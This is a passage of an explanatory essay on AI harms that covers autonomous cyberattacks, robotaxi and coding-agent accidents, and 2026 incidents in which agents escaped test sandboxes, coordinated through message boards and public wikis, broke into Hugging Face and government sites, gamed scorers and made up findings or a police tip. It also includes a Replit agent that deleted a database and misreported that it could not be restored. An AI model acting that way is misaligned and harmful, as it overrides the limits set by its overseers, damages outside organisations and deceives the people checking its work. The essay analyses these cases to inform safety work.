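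The share of attacks that AI ran is harder to explain away, although it is probably biased too. An attack with no human in the loop is more newsworthy than one in which a criminal asked a chatbot to fix some code. It's also easier to spot, because unsupervised agents leave noisier traces, as Riley reports. If an attack that AI ran was three times as likely to get onto the list as one where it only helped, correcting for that would bring the 2026 share down from 45% to about 21%, and the 2025 share from 16% to about 6%. The share would still have more than tripled in a year. Bias could explain the whole rise only if it had grown rapidly, which is possible given how much attention the subject now gets.

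The list's categories are hard to compare for two reasons. Many of the early entries are frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which are hardly hacking. The list also counts operations instead of victims, so a hacker whose agents enter 100 companies adds one entry, the same as a fraudster who makes one fake phone call. It may therefore understate the share of damage from autonomous attacks.

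### Taking the autonomy away

For the removal test, a reasonable measure of harm is the number of organisations an attacker breaks into in a month. If the model stayed as skilled but could only answer questions, and a person had to carry out every step, the attack would still be possible. People broke into networks long before language models existed, and Anthropic says none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. In several of the report's most serious cases, a human directed every step. The company concludes that autonomy and harm are separate axes.

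Without autonomous AI, an attacker needs more human labour. If autonomy multiplies the work each person can do by 5 to 10, the group behind the 2025 campaign would need five to ten times as many staff to cover its 30 targets without it, or would have to settle for three to six targets. A government can hire those staff, so part of the harm would still occur. The lone activist probably couldn't, so at the same multiplier his 42 targets would shrink to between four and eight. If he still got into a third of them, he would enter one to three organisations instead of 14. Autonomy therefore increases the scale of misuse but isn't required for it, and it matters most to attackers who have few people to help them.

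Labour costs also determine which organisations are worth attacking. In the autumn campaign, about one attempt in twelve succeeded. If a skilled person had spent ten hours on each site at $60 an hour, with the same success rate, each breach would have cost $7,200. At that price, an organisation worth $1,000 to a thief would not have been worth attacking, but at $50 it easily is. The multiplier can therefore expose smaller organisations to attacks they would otherwise have avoided, even though nothing about the attack itself requires an autonomous system.

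Hiring more people may not match the speed of AI agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on a criminal group whose agents carried out a whole campaign in under six hours. Google's chief analyst John Hultquist told the publication that criminals will gravitate to attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to. If a firm needs a day to install a patch, an attack that arrives after six hours succeeds, while one that arrives after two days fails however many people the attacker employs. A large human team working in shifts could close some of this gap, but each handover and approval takes time.

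These attacks also depend on capability, because autonomy doesn't help an agent that can't find or exploit a weakness. Generality matters less, since the attacks didn't require a model that could also do unrelated tasks such as writing poems. But a hacking agent does need some range within its field, because every network is arranged differently. In the 2025 campaign, the agents also had to judge which stolen documents were valuable.

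Goal-directedness matters in a similarly limited way. An agent that adjusts when something fails can continue where a fixed script would stop, but a person sets the overall goal. If the model stopped after each step, the scaffolding could call it again, as the mailing program did in the spam example.

This makes autonomy hard to restrict. A company can require its own staff to approve an agent's actions, but it can't make criminals keep human approval steps in their attacks. Model providers can ban accounts, as Anthropic did in the 2025 case, which removes both the capability and the autonomy. But bans work only on models the provider hosts, and exploit_agent could also use models that ran on the attackers' own machines.

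### False findings and better models

The multiplier in the 2025 campaign was arguably smaller than it looks, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators had to check everything carefully, and it considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If a stage took four hours of AI work and ten minutes of human approval, the ratio would be 24 to 1. Checking ten claimed findings at two minutes each would raise the human time to half an hour and lower the ratio to 8 to 1.

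Unreliable agents therefore take up human time, but how much depends on the kind of attack. A program can test whether a password works by trying it, and at least one operation in Anthropic's 2026 report had a routine that re-tested the agents' findings before adding them to its results. It is much harder to check automatically whether an agent has summarised a stolen document correctly. Errors also matter less to a thief with 1,200 targets, who can ignore the failures, than to a spy, who could make a serious mistake by acting on a false summary.

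False results, the problem that Anthropic identified, were still common in late 2026. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. But attackers have found a kind of crime in which false results matter less.

This may also be why experienced people keep an advantage in some operations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state groups still have an edge in sophisticated, long-running attacks on chosen targets. An AI agent that attracts attention does more harm to a spy who wants to stay inside a ministry's network for a year than to a thief who plans to leave the same day. Costello expects smaller criminal groups to benefit because AI makes it cheaper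 to do work that might previously have needed a specialist.

The objection that capability rose at the same time as autonomy is harder to answer. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that AI systems have become better at hacking and more able to act on their own. If both changed between 2024 and 2026, we can't tell from the growth in AI-run attacks how much each contributed. Capability and autonomy also depend on each other, because errors accumulate over a long task and an attacker gains little by letting an unreliable agent run overnight.

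A researcher could separate the effect of autonomy from that of capability by giving the same model the same practice networks, with and without a person approving each stage, and counting the successful intrusions per hour of human work. Threat reports can't supply that comparison, since they describe whatever attackers happened to do. The closest is a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk actors had come to differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they organised the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. Since these people all had access to models from the same company, this is some evidence that autonomy matters separately from capability. It's fairly weak, though, because the models improved during that year and the most ambitious attackers may have been the first to build better scaffolding.

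The objection limits what the labour calculation can show. The multiplier of 5 to 10 describes how the work was divided in one campaign with a model from 2025, so adding autonomy to another model would not necessarily produce five to ten times the harm. For a weak model, the multiplier would be close to one, or below one if the operator spent longer correcting the agent than he would have spent doing the job himself.

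### When misuse means delegating to an agent

Misuse and misalignment are less obviously separate problems when a criminal gives an agent one instruction and the agent does everything else. Richard Ngo argues in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the distinction isn't very useful. He says that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something autonomously, and that the result will look much like a misaligned system acting on its own "except for the very first bit".

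Ngo argues that the same technical defences work against both human misuse and misbehaviour by the AI itself. Monitoring users for malicious requests requires much of the same equipment as detecting a model that behaves badly unprompted. Finding a hidden trigger that a saboteur planted in a model is similar to finding the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behaviour. Ngo also thinks policy should depend more on who is involved than on whether a human or an AI initiated the harm. For instance, restricting public access to models might hinder a terrorist who wants a biological weapon, but it would not stop a government that has its own models, and it might deprive defenders of useful tools.

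He instead proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. He argues that for most purposes, defenders don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

When an AI agent attacks a computer system, the defender's first few hours would be much the same whether or not a person ordered the attack. A hospital whose records are being stolen has to disconnect the same machines whether or not a gang sent the agent. Attacks that nobody ordered are no longer hypothetical, since in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems they had not been told to attack.

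For anyone trying to prevent the next attack, it matters a great deal whether a person ordered the last one. If a criminal did, the police can arrest him and the provider can close his account, and an honest customer using the same model poses no such danger. If nobody did, there is no culprit to stop, and the same thing may happen to the next honest customer until the developer changes the model or limits what it can do.

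Some remedies for criminal misuse conflict with remedies for attacks that a model starts on its own initiative. A model that follows its user's instructions exactly is less likely to start an attack itself, but it will also follow a criminal's instructions. Training it to refuse harmful orders protects against criminals by giving the model's judgement more weight against the user's, which is dangerous if that judgement is poor. A developer who treated the two problems as one could easily miss this trade-off.

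Ngo's description also fits operations like exploit_agent better than it fits the 2025 campaign. In the 2025 campaign, people intervened well after the start, at approval points where a refusal would have stopped the theft. An investigator could identify what they had approved and hold them responsible for it. In an operation like exploit_agent, people make almost all their decisions at the start, which is close to what Ngo had in mind. His argument therefore gets stronger as attackers remove the approval points, but it still matters whether the person who started the operation asked for the harm.

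## Self-driving cars and coding agents: accidents that become rarer as capability grows

Unlike the attacks described so far, accidents happen without anyone intending harm. The system has usually failed at a job that everyone involved wanted it to do well, so more capability should make accidents rarer. Cars provide the best evidence on whether it does, because governments collect crash reports and one robotaxi company publishes its cars' mileage.

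### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, while an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the driving system and the employee each failed to prevent the crash.

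The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. The design also did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

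The software calculated that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator a chance to take over. After the pause, the hardest braking that Uber allowed the software could no longer prevent a collision, and the software was designed not to use emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

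The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and she looked down again six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until one second before it. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. It names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

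The car would probably have done better with Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radar systems could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road, the braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing firm got broadly similar results when it recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car.

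### What the Waymo figures cover

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places, and weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
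|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row corresponds to about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars also had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

This is the company's own analysis, although it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did an independent study. Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers were hard to compare, mainly because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of every crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and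 kept those that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, however, and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

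The two analyses used different methods and their injury results nearly match, which is good evidence that the difference is real on the streets they cover. But the difference probably overstates how much better the software drives. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the cars may compare less well with a sober, attentive driver.

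The IIHS data can't show much about deaths. Human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would be expected to have 1.1 over the distance Waymo's cars covered. Waymo's cars had none, but there would be about a one in three chance of that even if they were as dangerous as human drivers.

Both analyses also leave out freeways, where Waymo has since had trouble. California barred its cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The state cited repeated incursions into construction zones, including one in which three cars entered an active closure. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt there and nothing was hit. The company paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Federal regulators also opened a recall query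 into 2,895 of its vehicles that month (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

Crash rates include errors like these only when they cause a crash, and a car could enter closed lanes many times before it encountered a road worker. The errors also suggest that skill on city streets doesn't fully carry over to other settings, so part of what the cars lack is generality within driving.

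### The risk of one trip and the total

A simple formula connects the safety of a single task with the total harm:

**expected harm = exposure × error rate × severity**

Exposure is the number of miles driven or tasks attempted, the error rate is the number of accidents per mile or task, and severity is the average harm per accident. Multiplying exposure by the error rate gives the expected number of accidents.

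Suppose a coding tool handles a million tasks a month and damages something in one of every 10,000, causing 100 accidents. A better version causes accidents a tenth as often per task, but it is so useful that people give it 20 times as many tasks. It now causes 200 accidents a month, twice as many as before. If customers also trust the new version with more valuable systems, so that the average accident does twice the damage, total harm quadruples.

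Waymo's total crashes also rose while its crash rate fell. Teoh and colleagues count 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The total nearly tripled because the cars drove about 4.4 times as far.

Judging the extra crashes requires an estimate of how many would have happened without the robotaxis. At the 2024 human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 160 crashes over the same distance. But robotaxis also drive empty, and some passengers might otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. Teoh and colleagues warn that this extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit. At the crash rates they found for the whole period, robotaxis would have to drive more than about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to increase the total number of crashes.

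When a coding agent does work that nobody would otherwise have done, its accidents add to the total, however rare they are per task, because they replace fewer human mistakes.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It ran commands that wiped the live database anyway, deleting records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

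Deleting the data did nothing to advance Lemkin's project, so the agent failed at its task, unlike OpenAI's agents in the later incidents, which did harm by succeeding at theirs. A more capable agent would have been more likely to obey the instruction and to understand what its commands would do. But the agent could do this damage only because it had access to the live data. If it had been working on a test copy, Lemkin would have lost a few minutes. Replit's remedy removes that access, which works however capable the agent is.

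Evidence on agents' reliability in general is more mixed than the evidence on cars. In 2025 METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and used those times to estimate the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. For the best models, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, but only about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR's 50% estimates for the best models passed ten hours in early 2026, with very wide margins of error.

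Better agents therefore fail less often at a task of a given length, but people respond by giving them longer tasks. In the earlier example, a system that got 99% of steps right finished about 82% of its 20-step tasks. If its error rate halves and its user doubles the tasks to 40 steps, it still finishes about 82%, and each failure wastes more work. Most of these failures hurt nobody, because code that doesn't run is just useless, but they become accidents when the agent has access to something that matters.

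Average success can also be a poor guide to rare mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task. An agent that finishes 90% of its tasks gets the same score whether it fails harmlessly on the rest or occasionally deletes a database.

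### Why people stop watching

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why having a person watch the system and step in when it fails is often a disappointing precaution. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to deal with whatever they could not foresee. The operator then spends most of the time watching a machine that works, which people do badly. The operator also gets little practice at the skills an emergency will demand, and even less as the machine becomes more reliable.

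The NTSB similarly calls the operator's distraction in the Tempe crash a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Studies of air traffic control and industrial monitoring have found the same pattern. The operator had completed that route 73 times with the software driving. But she was also streaming a video at work, which is misconduct, so the crash alone can't show how much of her inattention came from the software's apparent reliability. She was able to respond to warnings, and took the wheel within three seconds when the system warned her about 19 minutes before the crash that it was disengaging. The warning she got in the emergency came far too late.

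Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the person watching it catches 90% of these errors, so there is an accident every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the system five times as reliable, so it makes an error every 5,000 hours, but the person watching gets bored and catches only 40%. There is now an accident about every 8,300 hours, which is more often than before the improvement.

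This has a limit, because the watcher can at most miss every error. In this example, a system more than ten times as reliable as the original would have fewer accidents even if the watcher caught none of its errors. The dangerous range is in between, where a system is reliable enough that watching it is boring but still needs to be watched. Many cars on sale today may be in that range, since they steer and brake for themselves but need a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising such cars is monotonous enough to wear down attention, and that many drivers trust them too much.

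### Putting a person back in charge

For the removal test, harm is measured in crashes per million miles, or damaged systems per million coding tasks. Removing autonomy gives the decisions back to a person, which helps only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the system. An attentive human driver would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. But on the streets where Waymo operated, having ordinary drivers cover the same miles would have roughly tripled the crashes.

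A supervisor in each Waymo car might catch some of the remaining errors, but probably not many. In 53 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was not the striking vehicle, and in 28 it was standing still. Supervisors can also make mistakes. In one of Uber's earlier test incidents, the operator took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, although doing nothing could have been worse.

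Human approval is much more promising for the database than for the car, because a deletion can wait. The software in Tempe detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, whereas Lemkin could have taken hours to decide whether to erase his records. He had told the agent to consult him, but this safeguard relied on an unreliable agent to comply. A permission setting that blocks deletions until a person confirms them does not depend on the agent's compliance. It should ask for approval only rarely, for irreversible actions, because someone who has to approve 200 harmless commands a day will soon approve them without reading.

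One way to limit a self-driving car's generality is to keep it off roads it handles badly, as California has done, which prevents accidents on those roads. Making the software cope with fewer situations would also limit generality, but it would cause accidents wherever the car still drove. Uber's software already coped with too few situations, because it couldn't deal with somebody crossing in the middle of a block.

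Lowering a system's capability makes these accidents more common if people use and supervise it in the same way. But people watch a bad system more closely and use it less, and no regulator would knowingly let Uber's 2018 software drive around Tempe with nobody in the car. A weaker system might therefore cause fewer accidents in total, because fewer people would rely on it. That could be a gain for coding agents if the abandoned tasks weren't worth much, but probably not for robotaxis, because many of the passengers would ride with a human driver instead.

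## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents: harm from capable pursuit of an assigned task

During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Unlike the car in Tempe and the coding agent that wiped Jason Lemkin's database, they did harm because they were good at getting around obstacles to finishing their tasks. Such accidents become more likely as capability grows, at least up to a point.

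### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI intended the sandboxes it used in July 2026 to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

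Neither restriction held. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks had set up a shared message board by 8 July and later reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were involved. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the company says the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board.

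Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so AI agents did most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

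OpenAI also set the dates that the review covered. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford believes OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. The counts are probably about right, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts, but their explanation of the agents' behavior is less certain.

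The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts.

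### Australian statistics and a German wiki

OpenAI was testing agents on questions about Australia, with no hacking task, when they entered an Australian government website. They had started looking for private data after failing to find the answers in public sources. Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, published evidence of the attacks on 23 September 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports that the site's defences blocked two attempts before the agents got in another way. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agents had downloaded unpublished figures from the national health-statistics agency but had not seen any patient data. OpenAI said the activity involved "several Australian government websites" and that its review was continuing.

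Other agents used public wikis to swap answers. In early September the Nightingale collective, who are independent researchers, reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first posts to 24 May. About 13,000 of the edits came in one week in June. The agents' messages suggest they were working on a timed web research test. When a moderator started deleting their pages, they made backup copies.

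OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Reuters' sources said the company had known for weeks and that its legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation or pressured employees to keep quiet, but Nolan notes that the company did not say when it found out. OpenAI argues that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents.

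The full extent of the incidents is still unclear. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most of these finds are small, and nobody has linked most of the new sites to a particular company.

### Similar behaviour at Anthropic

OpenAI's agents caused the most serious of these incidents, but other companies' models have done similar things. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and that these cases were much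 less severe than incidents it reported in July and September.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A made-up witness statement could waste detectives' time or lead them to suspect an innocent person, and writing one requires no hacking skill.

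METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted, but the incidents are enough to rule out a problem limited to one company.

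### How a blocked task becomes a break-in

An early case at OpenAI shows the mechanism in a task that didn't involve hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online. Its sandbox had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break through one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and in July the same kind of search for a solution led to Hugging Face.

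Each of these agents was pursuing an assigned goal when something blocked the obvious way of reaching it. The agent then tried other ways that seemed promising. Whether harm followed depended on whether it was skilled enough to make one work. Adrian Culley, a security engineer at SafeBreach, told Deutscher that the agents in Australia treated an access restriction as "an obstacle rather than a boundary". A system that chooses actions by whether they achieve a result will do this unless its training or instructions also make it respect restrictions.

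OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

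Most of the trouble in ExploitGym came from tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

An agent's chance of getting past a restriction depends on both its skill and its persistence. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working (all the chances here are invented). An agent that gives up after 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, while one that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance. For an agent a hundred times less skilled, those figures fall to 0.01% and 1%. But if 1,200 of these weaker agents make 10 attempts each and share whatever they find, the chance that at least one gets through is about 11%. Sharing can therefore partly make up for a lack of skill,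 though the real effect would be smaller because copies of one model tend to try the same things.

### Taking the properties away

For the removal test, a reasonable measure of harm is the number of outside organisations whose systems the agents enter or alter without permission.

Lower capability would have prevented the worst harm. Agents that couldn't find new security flaws would have stayed in their sandboxes, as the agent that failed on 8 May did. But the wiki required much less skill and the false tip almost none, so weaker agents would still have caused minor incidents.

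More capability wouldn't always have made the incidents worse. An agent that can solve a hard task properly doesn't need to look for another way, and one that understood OpenAI's scorer better might have submitted its flag and stopped. But even a more capable agent can't solve an impossible task, and Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness.

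A narrow cyber agent would probably have attacked Hugging Face too, if it knew roughly what a professional hacker knows. OpenAI's agents guessed that the company might host useful material, and they read a research paper to learn about the scorer. A program that could only search one piece of software for bugs would have done neither.

Generality mattered more in Australia. The agents there were asked to answer questions, and a narrow system for looking up statistics would have had no hacking skills to use when it got stuck. A general agent can use any of its abilities on any task, so it may use harmful ones even when the assignment is harmless.

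An agent without goal-directedness would have tried the intended attack, reported that it didn't work and stopped. As in the spam example, scaffolding could supply much of the missing goal-directedness, here by prompting the model to try again until it passed.

Giving the agents less autonomy would also have helped. OpenAI gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and found that the longer they could work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. A shorter limit on each agent would have reduced this behavior, but perhaps by less than expected, because the agents passed their work on. The agent that started the main message board later gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent then directed hundreds of others.

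Given an impossible task, a system that only answered questions might have said it had failed, made up a flag or suggested looking on Hugging Face, but somebody else would have had to carry out the break-in. This protection is easy to lose, because adding scaffolding can turn such a system into an agent, as it did with the language models in these incidents.

OpenAI had already tried to remove one affordance, internet access, and the agents got it back. The removal test assumes that whoever lowers a property can keep it low, which is no longer true for the affordances of a highly capable agent. The agents on the wikis did not have to escape, because they had permission to use the web (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

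### Bad tasks or too much persistence

These incidents may have happened because the companies set bad tasks and gave their agents too much access. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents run with. It later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding software from its products cut the rate by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

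Some of Anthropic's earlier incidents fit this explanation even better. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that attacks a real company because it was told the company was fake has arguably made an honest mistake.

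The other explanation is that training produced agents that pursue a goal too persistently. The ExploitGym instructions clearly allowed only the intended weakness, so vague wording can't be the whole problem. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and usually went ahead anyway. Some refused to take part, but none alerted a human. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this looks more like misalignment than a mistake, because the agents recognised in their reasoning that they were going against the developers' intent.

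False information doesn't explain all of Anthropic's incidents either. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also says its models never strayed from their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but this is weaker evidence that persistence was to blame than it seems. The published accounts don't say how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. The persistent model had also trained while agents were already using an unauthorised message board, so it may have learned to look for one. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the board in July, but more than 90% of those active on it during the attack took part. An agent's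 situation and the influence of other agents clearly mattered a great deal.

Still, the claim that this was an outlier is only partly convincing. Agents behaved similarly when working on spreadsheets, questions about Australia and a timed research test, and impossible cyber tasks can't explain those cases. Persistence seems to explain why agents kept testing the restrictions on them in such different settings. Their access and skill determined how much damage they did when they got past those restrictions.

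The agents could have done all of this without having aims beyond the tests. They collected passwords and administrator access, which is power-seeking only in the limited sense that these things helped them pass. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how to cheat, but the purpose was still to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving the automated scorer. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incidents are poor evidence for or against long-term aims.

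The two explanations support different remedies. If the main problem is tasks and access, developers should remove impossible tasks, tell agents that they may stop, and isolate them better. Anthropic took this approach when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). If the main problem is persistence, developers have to change the training. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is grading how they complete a task as well as whether they do. But persistence also makes an agent useful, since one that stops at the first error message won't finish much work.

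Better monitoring makes sense on either view. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running on those tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Restricting access is quicker than retraining and easier to check, so it's the sensible first step. But next year's agents may get past barriers that stop the current ones. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. When thousands of agents run at once, even a hundredfold reduction in the number that join an attack may not be enough. It would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined this one, and a single agent found the passwords that the others used.

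OpenAI's follow-up test changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, so it can't show which change caused the difference in results. A more useful experiment would run the same model on the same impossible tasks, with and without explicit permission to stop, and change nothing else. If permission alone ended most of the break-in attempts, bad task design would be the better explanation, but if the attempts continued, the developer would have to change the model.

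## A robot hand that only seemed to grasp: misleading an overseer with and without intent

An overseer is the person or program that judges an AI system's work. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to satisfy an automated scorer, but people also judge much of the work AI does, and a system can win their approval by only appearing to have done the task. Training can produce this behaviour in a system that has no notion of the person judging it. A system could also do it deliberately, which requires a goal and some understanding of that person. The two cases need different remedies, but someone who has been fooled may not be able to tell which one occurred.

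### The hand and the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a backflip. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to score behaviour to match the person's choices, and the robot's program trains to get the highest score it can. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

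If one clip earns R₁ points and the other earns R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

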